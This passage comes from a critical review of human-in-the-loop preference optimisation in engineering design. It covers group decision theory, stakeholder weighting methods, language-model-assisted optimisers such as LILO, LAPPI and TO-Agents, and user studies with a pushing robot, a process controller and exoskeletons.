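- the group's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B;
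- no single person's ranking always decides the result.

Some teams can avoid the problem described by the theorem. If all three engineers judge the brackets by the weighted cost, each with their own weight, a circle is impossible. As w increases, the cost difference between any two brackets changes sign at most once, so the engineer with the middle weight is always in the majority. With weights of 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8, the group's ranking is that of the engineer at 0.65, which is C, B, A. No weight gives the order A, B, C, so the engineer who ranked the brackets that way must have used another criterion. With a third outcome, there is no longer a middle weight, and circles can occur.

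Engineers have argued for decades about how far Arrow's theorem applies to their work. George Hazelrigg, who raised the issue in 1996, holds that it covers every design problem with several criteria or several decision makers. This would include an engineer working alone, because each criterion gives a ranking of the designs, just as each voter gives a ranking of the candidates. Scott and Antonsson (1999), in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making*, reply that the theorem applies only indirectly, because Arrow's voters only rank the options, whereas engineering methods explicitly compare degrees of preference. An engineer can take into account, for example, that 2.0 mm is much worse than 1.5 mm.

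They also argue that engineering criteria are too orderly to produce circular rankings, since nearly all of them amount to "less is better", "more is better" or "closer to the target is better". *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem* (Gaertner, 2018) gives a counterexample with four options, a to d, in order of increasing power. The ranking by weight, lightest first, is a, b, c, d. The ranking by power-to-weight ratio is c, b, d, a, and the ranking by cost is d, a, b, c. Each ranking is sensible, but two of the three criteria favour a over b, two favour b over d, and two favour d over a.

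For a single user, a learned g largely avoids the problem. The user compares complete lists of outcomes, so the program never has to combine separate rankings for each criterion into an overall ranking. For a team, comparing degrees of preference helps only if the degrees mean the same thing for everyone. Pairwise comparisons can't establish that, because they don't determine the scale of each person's utility. According to McComb and colleagues, the theorem applies to a team's decisions early in a project, when members still disagree about what matters and how to measure it, but not after they have agreed on criteria and scales.

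Teams often fill in a chart of pairwise comparisons and add up the wins. Dym, Wood and Scott show in *Rank Ordering Engineering Designs* (2002) that this gives the same result as the *Borda count*, which awards points for each place in a ranking. Suppose three engineers use a weight of 0.8 and rank the brackets A, C, B, while two use a weight of 0.65 and rank them C, B, A. With two points for first place and one for second, C gets 7 points, A gets 6 and B gets 2, so C wins. If the team drops B, which is nobody's favourite, A beats C by three votes to two. This breaks Arrow's third condition. Dym and colleagues accept that this is devastating in theory but doubt that it is as harmful in practice.

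Averaging the engineers' costs would select A. If the costs of the two engineers who prefer C were more than doubled, the average would select C instead, and their choices between brackets don't show which scale is right.

People can also manipulate a vote. If two of the three engineers who want A pretend that C is the worst bracket, A wins the Borda count by 6 points to 5. No deterministic rule except dictatorship is completely immune to this. McComb and colleagues point out that members of a small team may know each other's preferences well enough to try this, and that they may do so in good faith because they believe their design is best for everyone. There is evidence of such voting in juries, but the researchers knew of none in design teams.

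### Scoring the group's satisfaction

van Heukelum, Binnekamp and Wolfert (2024), in *Socio-technical systems integration and design*, propose a method that returns a single design for a group. They call it Integrative Maximisation of Aggregated Preferences, or IMAP. Stakeholders draw a curve for each outcome they care about, which turns its value into a preference score from 0 to 100. Each curve has a weight, equal to the stakeholder's share of influence multiplied by the importance they give to that outcome. All the weights add up to 1. A program then combines the weighted scores into a group score, and a genetic algorithm searches for the design with the highest one.

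One of the two test cases was the installation of 36 floating wind turbines with 108 anchors. The energy company cared about duration and emissions, and the contractor about cost and keeping its fleet available for other work. The search was over vessels and anchor sizes. The table gives the preference scores, with weights in brackets. The *min-max* method, used here for comparison, minimises the largest weighted dissatisfaction. The plain average is a weighted average of the four scores, added here as a check.

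| Plan | Duration (0.30) | Emissions (0.20) | Cost (0.35) | Fleet (0.15) | Plain average | IMAP group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | 5 | 73 | 69 | 60 | 49 | 69 |
| Min-max | 43 | 15 | 38 | 97 | 44 | 0 |
| IMAP | 70 | 79 | 37 | 74 | 61 | 100 |

IMAP's plan takes 72.5 days, compared with 110.5 for the cheapest plan, and costs about €0.5 million more. The contractor's score for cost drops from 69 to 37, so whether this is the best plan for the group depends heavily on the weights. The researchers chose the weights themselves, and in the other case, a railway level crossing, they deliberately gave investment costs less weight than design offices usually do. A method can't determine how much influence each stakeholder deserves, and anyone who knows how the scores work can gain influence by drawing a steeper curve.

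The group scores also exaggerate the differences between designs, because the program sets the worst design to 0 and the best to 100. At the level crossing, IMAP scored 100 and min-max 81, but their plain averages are 89 and 85. The plain average also ranks IMAP's design first in both cases, so the results don't show that the more complicated aggregation is necessary. Van Heukelum and colleagues are right that preference scores have no true zero, and they object to adding the scores for that reason. But adding a constant to all of one stakeholder's scores changes every design's average by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same.

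A more serious objection is that IMAP's group scores depend on which designs are compared. The program normalises the scores within each set, so it needs a special step to compare one generation of the genetic algorithm with the next. Van Heukelum and colleagues consider this dependence realistic, but it means that adding a design nobody wants could change the scores of the others. The researchers also judged IMAP's results with the same tool that produces the scores IMAP maximises.

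The figures for the min-max wind plan also look wrong. The plan uses the same vessels as IMAP's plan plus a second barge, yet takes 91 days. The paper's formula for fleet use gives 0.175 for those vessels, but the results table gives 0.04. Boskalis, a marine contractor, has put the method to some practical use, with stakeholders revising their curves over several rounds. Van Heukelum and colleagues report that decision makers were mostly positive about the designs.

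### Letting stakeholders steer the alternatives

Energy planners sometimes give a group a varied set of designs to discuss instead of a single answer. One method for producing such a set, *modelling to generate alternatives*, dates from the late 1970s. It finds the cheapest design, then looks for others that are as different as possible but cost only slightly more. A national energy system has too many of these alternatives to compute them all, so someone has to decide which differences matter.

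Lombardi and Pfenninger (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs*, let stakeholders guide the search for designs. They tested this approach on a model of a carbon-neutral energy system for Portugal. The program first generated 260 designs that cost at most 10% more than the cheapest. Stakeholders would then pick their favourites, without having to explain their choices. For each favourite, the program checks which technologies that design uses at least 15% more or less than the average design. It then searches for new designs that differ from each other but shift the use of those technologies the same way, up or down, as the favourite does.

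Lombardi and Pfenninger assumed five preferences rather than involving real stakeholders. These included low imports, little hydrogen and no region with too many wind farms. For each preference, they randomly picked a favourite from the best 10% of the designs. The guided search produced 270 new designs. To measure the potential for consensus, they added up each design's performance on the five preferences with equal weights, and calculated the share of designs within 25% of the best total. This share rose from about 1% to about 18%. One of the new designs spread onshore wind farms much more evenly across the regions than its closest counterpart from the first set, and did about as well on the other preferences.

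This takes little effort from the stakeholders, and their favourites can reflect qualities that the model leaves out. But the program has to infer the reason for each choice. If a stakeholder picks a design for its low imports and that design also has a lot of offshore wind, the program may wrongly infer a preference for offshore wind. A high total on five equally weighted preferences is also weak evidence of agreement, since real groups can reject a design that does badly on the one point they care about. Nobody asked the stakeholders whether paying up to 10% more was acceptable.

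One of the five preferences, for building new infrastructure slowly, fared worse than before. Slower construction means building less of almost everything, but the search works by pushing particular technologies up or down, which often increases the total. Lowering the threshold from 15% to 10% spread the push over more technologies and recovered most of the loss, but the search then did less well at finding designs that rely less on central planning. Even then, people who wanted slower construction had a slightly smaller share of suitable designs than in the original set.

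## Preferences given in words or as edits to the design

When a user picks one design from several, the program has to infer the reason, as it did with the stakeholders' favourite energy systems. An engineer who thickens a strut shows which part of the design was wrong, and one who writes "too flimsy near the bolt holes" also gives the reason. But an optimiser can't use the edit or the comment directly. Each must first be converted into a constraint, a score or a comparison, which may not match what the user meant.

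### Editing a structure while it forms

Topology optimisation normally divides the available region into small elements and gives each one a density between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). In the version that Stewart and colleagues use, the program searches for the densities that make the structure stiffest with a fixed amount of material. An element's stiffness is roughly its density raised to a power, a setting that starts at 3. At 3, a half-dense element uses half the material of a solid one but has only an eighth of the stiffness, so the program tends to make each element solid or empty. A second setting, the filter radius, blends each element's density with those nearby, which stops members from becoming very thin. Both settings apply to the whole structure, so an engineer can't use either to correct a single strut.

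*Human-Informed Topology Optimization* (Ha and Carstensen, 2023) presents HiTop, a program that pauses partway through an optimisation so that the engineer can mark a region and ask for thicker or thinner members there. HiTop changes the feature size for that region, then continues optimising the stiffness of the whole structure. In an example from MIT's civil engineering department, users marked an area that looked likely to fail early, and the program removed the strut there and strengthened some of the others to compensate.

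Stewart and colleagues describe other programs that let designers draw an infill pattern or sketch changes to a structure. In *Designer preference-driven topology optimization using a human-in-the-loop neural network*, Tian, Qian and Yang object that each kind of edit usually needs its own mathematical analysis. Their neural network uses a single parameter to represent regions where material must be kept or removed.

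In HiTop, an edit changes the current structure but doesn't affect how the program designs the next one. A system could also treat the edit as evidence that the engineer prefers the edited design to the original. Suppose an engineer thickens a bracket's rib, which adds 0.1 kg and reduces deflection by 0.2 mm. This lowers the weighted cost only if 0.1w < 0.2(1 − w), so w, the weight on mass, must be below 2/3. That inference is wrong if the engineer thickened the rib because it looked flimsy or because the workshop can't make thin ones.

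### Predicting where the engineer will object

In the MIT news article *New AI “copilot” helps engineers design better structures*, Winn (2026) describes HiTopAI, a method that Dat Ha, Josephine Carstensen and colleagues published in *Communications Engineering*. According to the article, earlier attempts to add human judgement to topology optimisation slowed it down dramatically. In HiTopAI, a machine-learning model predicts which regions an engineer would want to change while the structure is still forming. The engineer looks at those regions and makes the members thicker or thinner, and the optimisation continues. No other edits are available yet.

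The model learned from synthetic feedback. Winn reports that the researchers generated likely human criticisms of thousands of designs, covering appearance, performance and ease of manufacture. Ha describes the idea as finding a pattern in a record of where people had made changes, but this record was simulated. The model therefore learned what the researchers expected engineers to dislike, and the program may not show real engineers the regions they would object to for other reasons. Real edits would be a better basis. Wang's *Data Acquisition for Enhancing Human-Informed Topology Optimization* presents a survey application intended for HiTop's further development.

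In demonstrations, the structures became easier to manufacture and their linear buckling load rose by 39%, while total design time grew by only 15 seconds compared with fully automatic methods. The buckling load is the load at which a slender member suddenly bows sideways. Optimising for stiffness alone does not account for it, and adding it to the objective makes the optimisation slower and more complicated, so a few quick edits could be used instead. One manufacturing problem the researchers had in mind was eight or more beams meeting at a single point.

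The buckling figure comes from a calculation, so it shows that the structures improved on something most engineers want, not that they matched a particular engineer's wishes. Winn doesn't name the structures or say who made the edits, so it's hard to tell how typical the 39% is. An engineer who thinks hard about each region will need more than 15 seconds.

### From a sentence to the next trial

*LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2026), short for *language-in-the-loop optimization*, lets the user answer in free text. It combines a language model with the Gaussian process preference model described earlier.

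1. Before any trials, the language model asks the user general questions about their goals.
2. The program tests a first batch of designs, chosen at random.
3. The language model receives all the outcomes and the conversation so far, and writes new questions. The user answers in their own words.
4. The language model goes through pairs of tested designs and labels the one that the user would probably prefer, given everything they have written.
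5. The program fits a Gaussian process to these labels, and an acquisition function picks the next batch. Steps 3 to 5 then repeat with the new results.

Suppose the user writes, "No more than 1.6 mm of deflection, and then as light as possible." Bracket A bends by 2.0 mm, so the user would prefer both B and C to it. C is lighter than B, so the user would prefer C to B. The program can work out the preference in all three pairs from this one sentence, and could do the same for many more pairs if it had tested more brackets.

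The number of pairs grows quickly. In the main tests, each batch had one design per design variable, so a problem with seven variables produced 56 designs in eight rounds, or 1,540 pairs. The language model labelled 64 pairs per round. The program chose the first few at random and the rest with qEUBO. It discarded the labels after each round and started again with the full conversation, so a later message could overturn an earlier interpretation.

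Kobalczyk and colleagues also tried asking the language model to score each design from 0 to 1. Having it compare pairs of designs gave better estimates of which design was best and led to better designs. Similarly, people tend to be more consistent when comparing options than when rating them.

LILO models the user's utility directly as a function of the design variables, whereas the two-model method in the previous section predicts the outcomes separately. An outcome in LILO can therefore be text or an image, provided the language model can interpret it, but the program can't ask the user about hypothetical outcomes, which the two-model method allows.

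### LILO's tests with simulated users

The main benchmark had ten test cases, including vehicle safety, a car cab, the thermal comfort of a room and the structure of a neural network. In each case, a hidden formula gave the true utility of every outcome. A second language model, which was given a written description of the formula, simulated the user and answered two questions per round. The score was the true utility of the best design tested so far, averaged over 32 runs.

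LILO was compared with four baselines. Two used ordinary Bayesian optimisation, one with two exact utility values per round and the other with two error-free comparisons per round. In the third, a language model read the user's messages and proposed designs without a utility model. The fourth kept LILO's labels and Gaussian process but used the language model instead of the acquisition function to propose designs.

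LILO did better than all four, especially in the early rounds. The two methods that used a language model to propose designs sometimes started well when the outcomes had meaningful names, but then hardly improved. The methods with exact values and comparisons gradually caught up with LILO. A message can describe the user's preferences in general terms, which is most useful at the start, while later choices between good designs need finer distinctions.

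In another test, a single message per round did as well as 8 to 16 comparisons in some conditions. Kobalczyk and colleagues caution that the effort of writing a message is hard to weigh against that of answering a comparison. At the speeds people reached in the pilot studies at Meta, 8 to 16 comparisons would take about one to three and a half minutes, and a carefully written message could easily take as long.

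The larger problem is that the simulated user knew the formula. An engineer who could describe their utility that well could write most of the objective themselves and would hardly need the system. Real users leave things out, contradict themselves and discover criteria halfway through. In the main experiments, the simulated user and LILO also used the same language model, Llama 3.3 70B, which may have made the messages easier to interpret than messages from a different source. The results show that LILO can make good use of clear and truthful messages. Kobalczyk and colleagues leave tests with human users to future work.

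### Turning a conversation into a solver's numbers

Kuroki, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025), in *LAPPI*, use the language model at an earlier stage, to set up an optimisation problem that an ordinary solver can handle. Their main example is a day trip. The user describes what they like, GPT-4 suggests places, and the user chooses some of them. GPT-4 then gives each place a preference score from 0 to 10 and estimates how long a visit takes. The user enters the limit on total time, and Google Maps supplies the travel times. The solver finds the route with the highest value of

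total preference score − 0.1 × total hours,

subject to the time limit. If the user doesn't like the route, they can continue the conversation and run the solver again.

The solver treats every number as exact. If GPT-4 estimates one hour for a museum where the user will spend three, the actual trip will exceed the time limit even though the planned route meets it. The system also uses the conversation only to fill in the numbers for a fixed type of problem. It can't add new kinds of constraint, such as one for a user who asks for an early lunch.

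Twelve people each planned three trips to cities they had never visited, with up to 20 minutes per trip. They planned one trip using LAPPI with one language model, one using LAPPI with two, and one using a combination of Google Maps, Google Search, ChatGPT and a spreadsheet. Kuroki and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the 24 problems that the LAPPI users had set up and asked it to find the routes itself.

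| | LAPPI, one model | LAPPI, two models | People with ordinary tools | GPT-4 as solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans within the time limit | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 23 of 24 |
| Average number of places | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Average total preference score | 38.8 | 36.5 | – | 27.9 |

The number of places for people with ordinary tools assumes an 8-hour day. The figures mainly show that a solver optimises better than a language model. GPT-4 supplied the preference scores and visit times, so the table can't show whether those inputs were right.

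The participants' own ratings are better evidence on that point, but they are mixed. People found LAPPI more efficient and easier to use than the ordinary tools, and they were more confident in their plans. They also thought the suggested places reflected their preferences better. But their ratings of whether the final plan reflected their preferences did not differ significantly between the tools (p = 0.174). All the tools scored well on this question, and a study of 12 people could miss a moderate difference.

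### Choosing among the optimiser's candidates

*Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (Niwa, Koyama and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model a narrower role. Bayesian optimisation proposes eight promising designs for the next trial. The designer can type a request such as "I want to explore variations with larger font sizes", and the language model picks the design that fits it best and explains the choice. The designer can accept the suggestion or move the sliders by hand.

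This limits the harm from a misunderstanding. If the language model misinterprets the request, the designer tests one design that the optimiser had already selected as worth trying. The Gaussian processes model only the measured outcomes, so the request doesn't distort their predictions either. However, the system doesn't model the designer's utility, and it can satisfy a request only as well as the best of the eight candidates does.

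Niwa and colleagues asked 18 people with experience of interface design or software development to tune three web apps, each with five settings and two outcomes such as speed and accuracy. The outcomes came from formulas instead of tests with real users. Each participant worked with the cooperative system, with Bayesian optimisation alone, and by hand. The study measured success by *hypervolume*, which for two outcomes is the area of outcome combinations that at least one of the discovered designs matches or beats.

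Bayesian optimisation alone achieved a significantly larger hypervolume than the cooperative system or working by hand, which did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.071). But participants felt more in control with the cooperative system than with Bayesian optimisation alone, and 12 of the 18 preferred it overall. In a second study, the cooperative system matched the performance of an earlier system in which designers marked ranges of settings to avoid, and it required less mental effort.

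The lower hypervolume doesn't necessarily mean that the requests led to worse designs. Hypervolume measures how well the designs cover the whole trade-off, whereas a designer who asks for speed over accuracy is interested in one part of it. The formulas also had no term for the app's appearance. The study therefore measured how much hypervolume was lost when designers steered the search, but not whether they preferred the resulting designs.

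### Agents that revise a structure towards a style

TO-Agents, developed by Stewart and colleagues, changes the settings of a topology optimiser until the structure has the look that a designer described. The designer supplies the loads and supports, sees the first result and makes one comment, which in the tests was a request for tree-like branching. After that, the system works alone. A language model that can interpret images receives six views of the structure and recommends new settings. The optimiser runs again, and a second model, the judge, scores each structure from 1 to 5. The scores, images and settings go into the history for the next revision.

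The test problems were a cantilever beam and a phone stand, each with ten runs of four revisions. On each problem, six of the ten runs produced at least one structure that satisfied the human designer. When the researchers removed the images and the history, one of ten phone-stand runs succeeded. A gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Over the revisions, the judge's average score rose from 2.5 to 3.5 on the phone stand but fell from 3.3 to 3.1 on the beam.

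Four people also scored all the structures, using the same instructions as the judge. The table gives the agreement between pairs of raters as Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| | Phone stand | Cantilever beam |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.24 to 0.58 | 0.22 to 0.32 |
| A person and the judge | 0.12 to 0.16 | −0.11 to 0.02 |

On the phone stand, the judge agreed with people somewhat more than chance. On the beam, it did no better than chance, partly because it gave middling scores to structures that people considered poor. Stewart and colleagues argue that its average scores were close to people's and that it can still indicate the right direction. But the system bases each revision on the highest-scoring structure, so errors in individual scores matter too.

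Another weakness was that the judge's instructions rewarded overall complexity, while the designer wanted an orderly hierarchy of branches. In one phone-stand run, the judge gave its highest score to a structure that the designer rejected as disordered. The judge's agreement with the four raters couldn't reveal this problem, because the raters followed the same instructions.

Without a statistical model of how the settings affect the result, the system has trouble identifying which change helped. In one run, it made two sensible changes but also increased the filter radius, wrongly predicting that this would make members thinner. The score rose, so it kept increasing the radius, and two revisions passed before it reversed course. In another run, it changed six settings at once and the score fell from 4 to 1.

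The model that recommended the settings also broke an explicit rule in one run, when it recommended a filter radius of 1.0 and then 0.5 although the instructions set a minimum of 1.5. This doesn't fit Stewart and colleagues' conclusion that the agents consistently respected design constraints. The model was small, with 7 billion parameters, so a stronger one might make fewer such mistakes.

### Preferences the user never stated

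A message rarely covers every choice that the optimiser has to make. For example, the user who wanted at most 1.6 mm of deflection and then the lightest bracket didn't say how to compare two brackets that both exceed the limit. One might weigh 1.1 kg and bend by 1.7 mm, and the other 0.9 kg and 1.9 mm. The user might have no preference between them, but each of LILO's labels must mark one design as better, so the language model has to choose using its general knowledge of what people want.

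That knowledge can be useful. Kobalczyk and colleagues found that a short description of the variables and outcomes helped the language model choose better starting designs. The model's knowledge is less helpful for users with unusual requirements, who have the most reason to want a system that learns from them.

Suppose an engineer says that mass matters more than deflection. Weights on mass of 0.65 and 0.75 both fit that statement, but the first selects bracket C and the second selects bracket A. If a language model writes only 0.75 into the objective, the solver returns A with no sign that the engineer's statement also allowed C.

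Kobalczyk and colleagues reply that LILO's language model only supplies evidence, and that a separate Gaussian process determines how much weight that evidence gets. The process treats each label as a noisy answer, so its estimates stay uncertain where labels conflict or the program has tested no similar designs. The acquisition function can then select designs from these uncertain areas to test, and the user can comment on the results.

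This works for scattered mistakes, but not for an assumption that the language model makes every time. Suppose the program starts with even odds that the user prefers rounded corners, and treats each label as having a one in ten chance of being wrong. If ten independent labels all favour rounded corners, the odds are about 3.5 billion to one that the user prefers them. If all ten labels come from one guess by the language model, they are worth no more than a single label, and the odds are only nine to one. The Gaussian process receives only the labels, so it treats both cases the same way.

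The experiments support part of the reply. LILO did better than the version in which a language model proposed the designs, so an acquisition function that uses the model's uncertainty helps the search. Kobalczyk and colleagues also report that the labels were accurate and improved as messages accumulated. But the hidden formula always gave an answer, and the simulated user could always describe it. The main experiments scored the designs LILO found, so they don't show whether its uncertainty was larger where the language model had been guessing.

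A user could check this by comparing a few of the same pairs without seeing the language model's labels. If the user's answers often differed from the labels, or were "no difference" where the model had picked one outcome, the program could give the labels less weight and ask the user about those outcomes. Kobalczyk and colleagues suggest combining free text with structured answers in future work, though mainly to make the utility estimates more reliable.

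## Tests of the whole loop with people and machines

LILO's simulated user was a language model that was given the hidden formula. Most other benchmarks leave out the language model and use a formula to pick the better of two designs. De Witte and colleagues point out that most work on preferential Bayesian optimisation relies on tests of this kind. The tests are easy to run and repeat, and they show exactly how far each search ended from the best design. But they always use the fixed utility function that the method assumes, so they leave out what happens when a person gets tired or notices a fault that nobody measured.

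When a person judges the designs, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so researchers need another way to check the result. Some of the checks in the following studies are much harder to pass than others.

### A robot that pushes a block

An earlier example of a cost function that did not match the judgement of the expert who wrote it came from a robot study by De Witte and colleagues at Ghent University. An industrial robot arm with a finger-like tool pushed a square block across a flat surface to a target. The design variables were four time constants, which set how quickly the controller corrects the block's position in two directions, its angle, and the finger's point of contact. After each push, someone put the block back by hand, so its starting position varied by about 3 mm. The same settings could therefore produce slightly different pushes, adding noise unrelated to the expert's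 judgement.

De Witte and colleagues first compared several acquisition functions in simulation, where the expert's cost function determined the winner of each comparison, and found that most performed about equally well. They then tested three on the real robot: EUBO; DuelUCB, which compares the best push so far with one chosen using an upper confidence bound; and EIIG, which combines the chance of improvement with the information gained. An expert chose the better push in each pair. Each run had 15 comparisons, the first two random, so it required 30 pushes. Three runs with each algorithm gave 135 choices in total. The researchers consider 30 trials realistic, about as many tuning steps as an expert would normally take.

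In the researchers' example, one push before the optimisation took about 20 seconds, and the best push afterwards took about 6. Two of the four settings for the best push are at the limits of their allowed ranges, and the algorithms occasionally got stuck repeatedly proposing the limit for one setting. A better controller may therefore lie outside the ranges the researchers chose.

The researchers refitted the expert's cost function after seeing real pushes. They changed its weights on time, squared distance from the target and abrupt sideways motion from (0.1, 1, 1) to (0.035, 7.5, 11.0). A unit of distance or sideways motion originally counted ten times as much as a second of time. After the change, a unit of distance counted about 214 times as much and a unit of sideways motion about 314 times. Even with this refit, the new function still did not match some of the expert's choices.

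Among pushes that ended further from the target, distance predicted the expert's choice no better than chance. De Witte and colleagues also checked whether the expert's priorities shifted during a run, but found no repeatable pattern. One of their findings is hard to reconcile with the refit. Sideways motion received the largest weight because the expert disliked aggressive pushes, yet the choices followed that term less closely than the other two. Both can be true because the size of a weight depends on the units, so the weights are a poor guide to what decided the expert's choices.

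EUBO did best on the robot, followed by DuelUCB and EIIG. This ranking is weak evidence about which algorithm works best for a person, because the researchers ran each algorithm only three times and scored the runs with the refitted cost function, which the expert didn't fully agree with.

### Optimising the learned cost without the expert

De Witte and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to the expert's comparisons to estimate a cost for any combination of the four settings. They then stopped updating the model and searched it with ordinary Bayesian optimisation, without consulting the expert. The search found settings with a lower learned cost than the expert-led runs had reached.

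That comparison is circular, because the search minimised the same learned cost that the researchers used to score it. If the model had wrongly given jerky pushes a low cost, the search would have found jerky pushes and scored just as well. The low score shows that the optimiser worked, but not that the expert would like the result.

The independent evidence is the expert's opinion of the pushes the robot then made with the new settings. That opinion matched the model's predictions. The measurements also give some support, since all the pushes with a low learned cost reached the target and motion was smoother at lower costs.

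This evidence is still weak. De Witte and colleagues don't report how many pushes the expert judged, how often the expert agreed with the model, or whether the expert knew which pushes the model favoured. Someone who expects a good push may overlook its faults. A blind comparison would have been easy to add. The expert could have watched pairs of pushes, one from the new search and one from the earlier runs, in random order, and picked the better of each pair. If the new search had won at least nine of ten comparisons, luck would have been an unlikely explanation, because that happens by chance only about once in 100 attempts.

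The learned cost also depends directly on the controller settings, so it applies only to this block on this surface. With a heavier block, the same settings would produce a different push, but the model would give it the same cost. De Witte and colleagues say machines need retuning because of changes in materials, weather and wear, and these changes also make such a model unreliable. A utility function of the measured outcomes, as in the two-model method described earlier, would be more likely to remain valid under new conditions.

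### A process controller with one expert

Coutinho, Castillo and Reis (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop controller tuning using Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, tuned a PI controller, a simple and very common relative of the PID controller. It reacts to the current error and to the error accumulated over time, and it has two settings, the gain and the integral time. The researchers intended the method for industrial processes but tested it on a small simulation. A human expert from outside the team judged the results and wanted "a fast and stable response, with minimal overshoot and moderate controller action".

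They compared three methods. The first used EUBO to choose pairs for the expert to compare. The second searched for the whole Pareto-optimal set, using the total error and the total movement of the controller as its outcomes. The third showed the expert random pairs. In a preference-based search, the expert made 30 comparisons among ten initial settings, then ten comparisons between new pairs, which required 30 simulated experiments in total. At the end of each trial, the expert saw one response from each method and picked a favourite.

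The expert picked the preference-based result in three of five trials. Someone choosing at random from three options would do so at least three times in 21% of cases, so this is weak evidence that the expert preferred it. Coutinho and colleagues then repeated the test with half as many experiments and only 15 comparisons. This time the expert picked the preference-based result in all five trials, which would happen by chance in less than 1% of cases.

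Luck may partly explain why the method did better with less data, but the smaller budget probably also hurt the competing methods more. A search for the whole Pareto-optimal set spreads its trials over the full range of trade-offs, so with only 15 trials it may have tested few designs near the expert's favourite. The expert also saw only three designs from each Pareto-optimal set, which put this search at a disadvantage in both tests.

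The recommended settings also varied. With the larger budget, the preference-based search recommended gains from 5.7 to 14.7 in the five trials, although the expert and the stated goal were the same each time. Either the expert liked different responses about equally, or some searches missed the settings the expert liked best.

Tests on hardware often use numerical ratings as feedback. Stenger and colleagues cite several experiments in robotics and control in which people gave such ratings and ordinary Bayesian optimisation chose the trials.

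### Walking in an exoskeleton

A leg exoskeleton is a wearable robot that moves or supports the user's legs. Users care a great deal about comfort, but no standard measurement captures it. Some researchers adjust exoskeletons to reduce the energy the wearer uses, but this doesn't work for Wandercraft's Atalante because that exoskeleton does the walking for the wearer.

In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) had three able-bodied people each try 20 gaits in the Atalante exoskeleton. The program chose from 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 cm. After each trial, the user compared the new gait with the previous one, because people had trouble remembering more than two. Users could also ask for longer or shorter steps. The program recorded each request as a comparison in which the user preferred the requested step length, even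 though they had not yet tried it.

The researchers checked the result using the step lengths with the highest, average and lowest estimated utility. Each of the three users walked with these step lengths in random order and ranked them without knowing the estimates. All three users' rankings matched the model's. Random rankings would have a 1 in 216 chance of all matching, but telling the best step length from the worst is an easy test.

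Six months later, *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to six settings, including step width and the tilt of the pelvis. Ten values for each setting would give a million possible gaits, too many to re-estimate after every answer. The program therefore considers only the gaits it already has feedback on and those along a random line through the current favourite. Six able-bodied volunteers who had never used an exoskeleton each tried 30 gaits in about an hour, plus an hour of setup.

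The users then compared their learned gait with four random ones, without knowing that the learning phase had ended. Four users preferred the learned gait every time, one preferred it three times and one only once. That is 20 wins out of 24, and choosing at random would produce at least that many less than once in 1,000 attempts. However, a gait that is better than 83% of the alternatives would also win about 83% of comparisons with random gaits, so the test can't show that the learned gaits were close to the best.

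*Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) describes a stricter check. After making 12 comparisons on a treadmill and then resting, users compared their preferred assistance profile with an altered version of it. A user who can't tell the two apart may have no preference at that level of detail, so a "no difference" answer would be useful. *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also covers adjusting assistance to users' preferences.

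Tucker and colleagues also asked in 2020 whether one formula could predict everyone's choices. They tried two simple formulas. One favours static balance, which keeps the body's weight over the feet, and the other favours dynamic balance, which lets the wearer's momentum carry them into the next step. They also fitted a more complicated formula to five of the users and tested it on the sixth. The table shows how many of each user's choices the formulas predicted.

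| Formula | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 | User 5 | User 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the other five users | 75% | 100% | 62.5% | 75% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Dynamic balance | 100% | 100% | 50% | 75% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Static balance | 50% | 75% | 37.5% | 50% | 100% | 75% |

Tucker and colleagues write that the fitted formula and the dynamic balance formula both capture the preferences of five of the six users. The table supports this for the fitted formula, but the dynamic balance formula beats guessing for only three users. A manufacturer who used the other five users' formula for User 5 would have given them gaits that they disliked. Each percentage rests on only a few choices, but the contrast between User 5 and the others is large enough to support learning from each user separately.

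Atalante's intended users have impaired mobility, and Tucker and colleagues expect people with paraplegia to have different preferences from the able-bodied volunteers. Preferences may also change as someone gets used to the device, and an hour of walking is too short to detect that.

### Designers led by an optimiser

These tests checked whether people liked the final result, but not how they felt about the process. *Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Designing Interaction Techniques* (Chan, Dudley and colleagues, 2022) studied both. Its optimiser maximised measured speed and accuracy instead of a learned preference, so the designers' opinions did not influence which designs it proposed.

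The 40 participants, all novice designers, worked on a way to touch distant objects in virtual reality. The virtual hand follows the real one up to a certain distance and then moves ahead of it. Two design variables controlled this movement, and two controlled a vibration that signals contact. Half of the participants had an hour to set the variables themselves. The other half tested 40 designs that the optimiser proposed, then chose three of the Pareto-optimal ones.

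| Average per participant | Designer leads | Optimiser leads |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent designing | 52 min | 78 min |
| Designs formally tested | 12.5 | 40 |
| Time to touch a target with the final designs | 1,120 ms | 1,185 ms |
| Overshoot with the final designs | 2.2 cm | 1.5 cm |
| Mental demand | 14.9 | 8.4 |
| Effort | 24.9 | 13.7 |
| Expressiveness | 44.9 | 23.0 |

The last three rows are scores from standard questionnaires. Overshoot, mental demand, effort and expressiveness differed significantly between the groups, but the time to touch a target did not. People led by the optimiser also reported much less *agency* (the feeling of doing the designing themselves) and much less ownership of the result. The groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the final designs or their confidence in them.

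Some of the improvement in accuracy may be due to practice, because each participant's own performance determined how good their final designs looked. Each formal test consisted of touching 36 targets. The optimiser's group touched 1,440 targets during testing, compared with about 450 for the designers who led their own search. Those designers also tried out about 260 designs informally, so the difference in total practice was smaller than the difference in formal testing.

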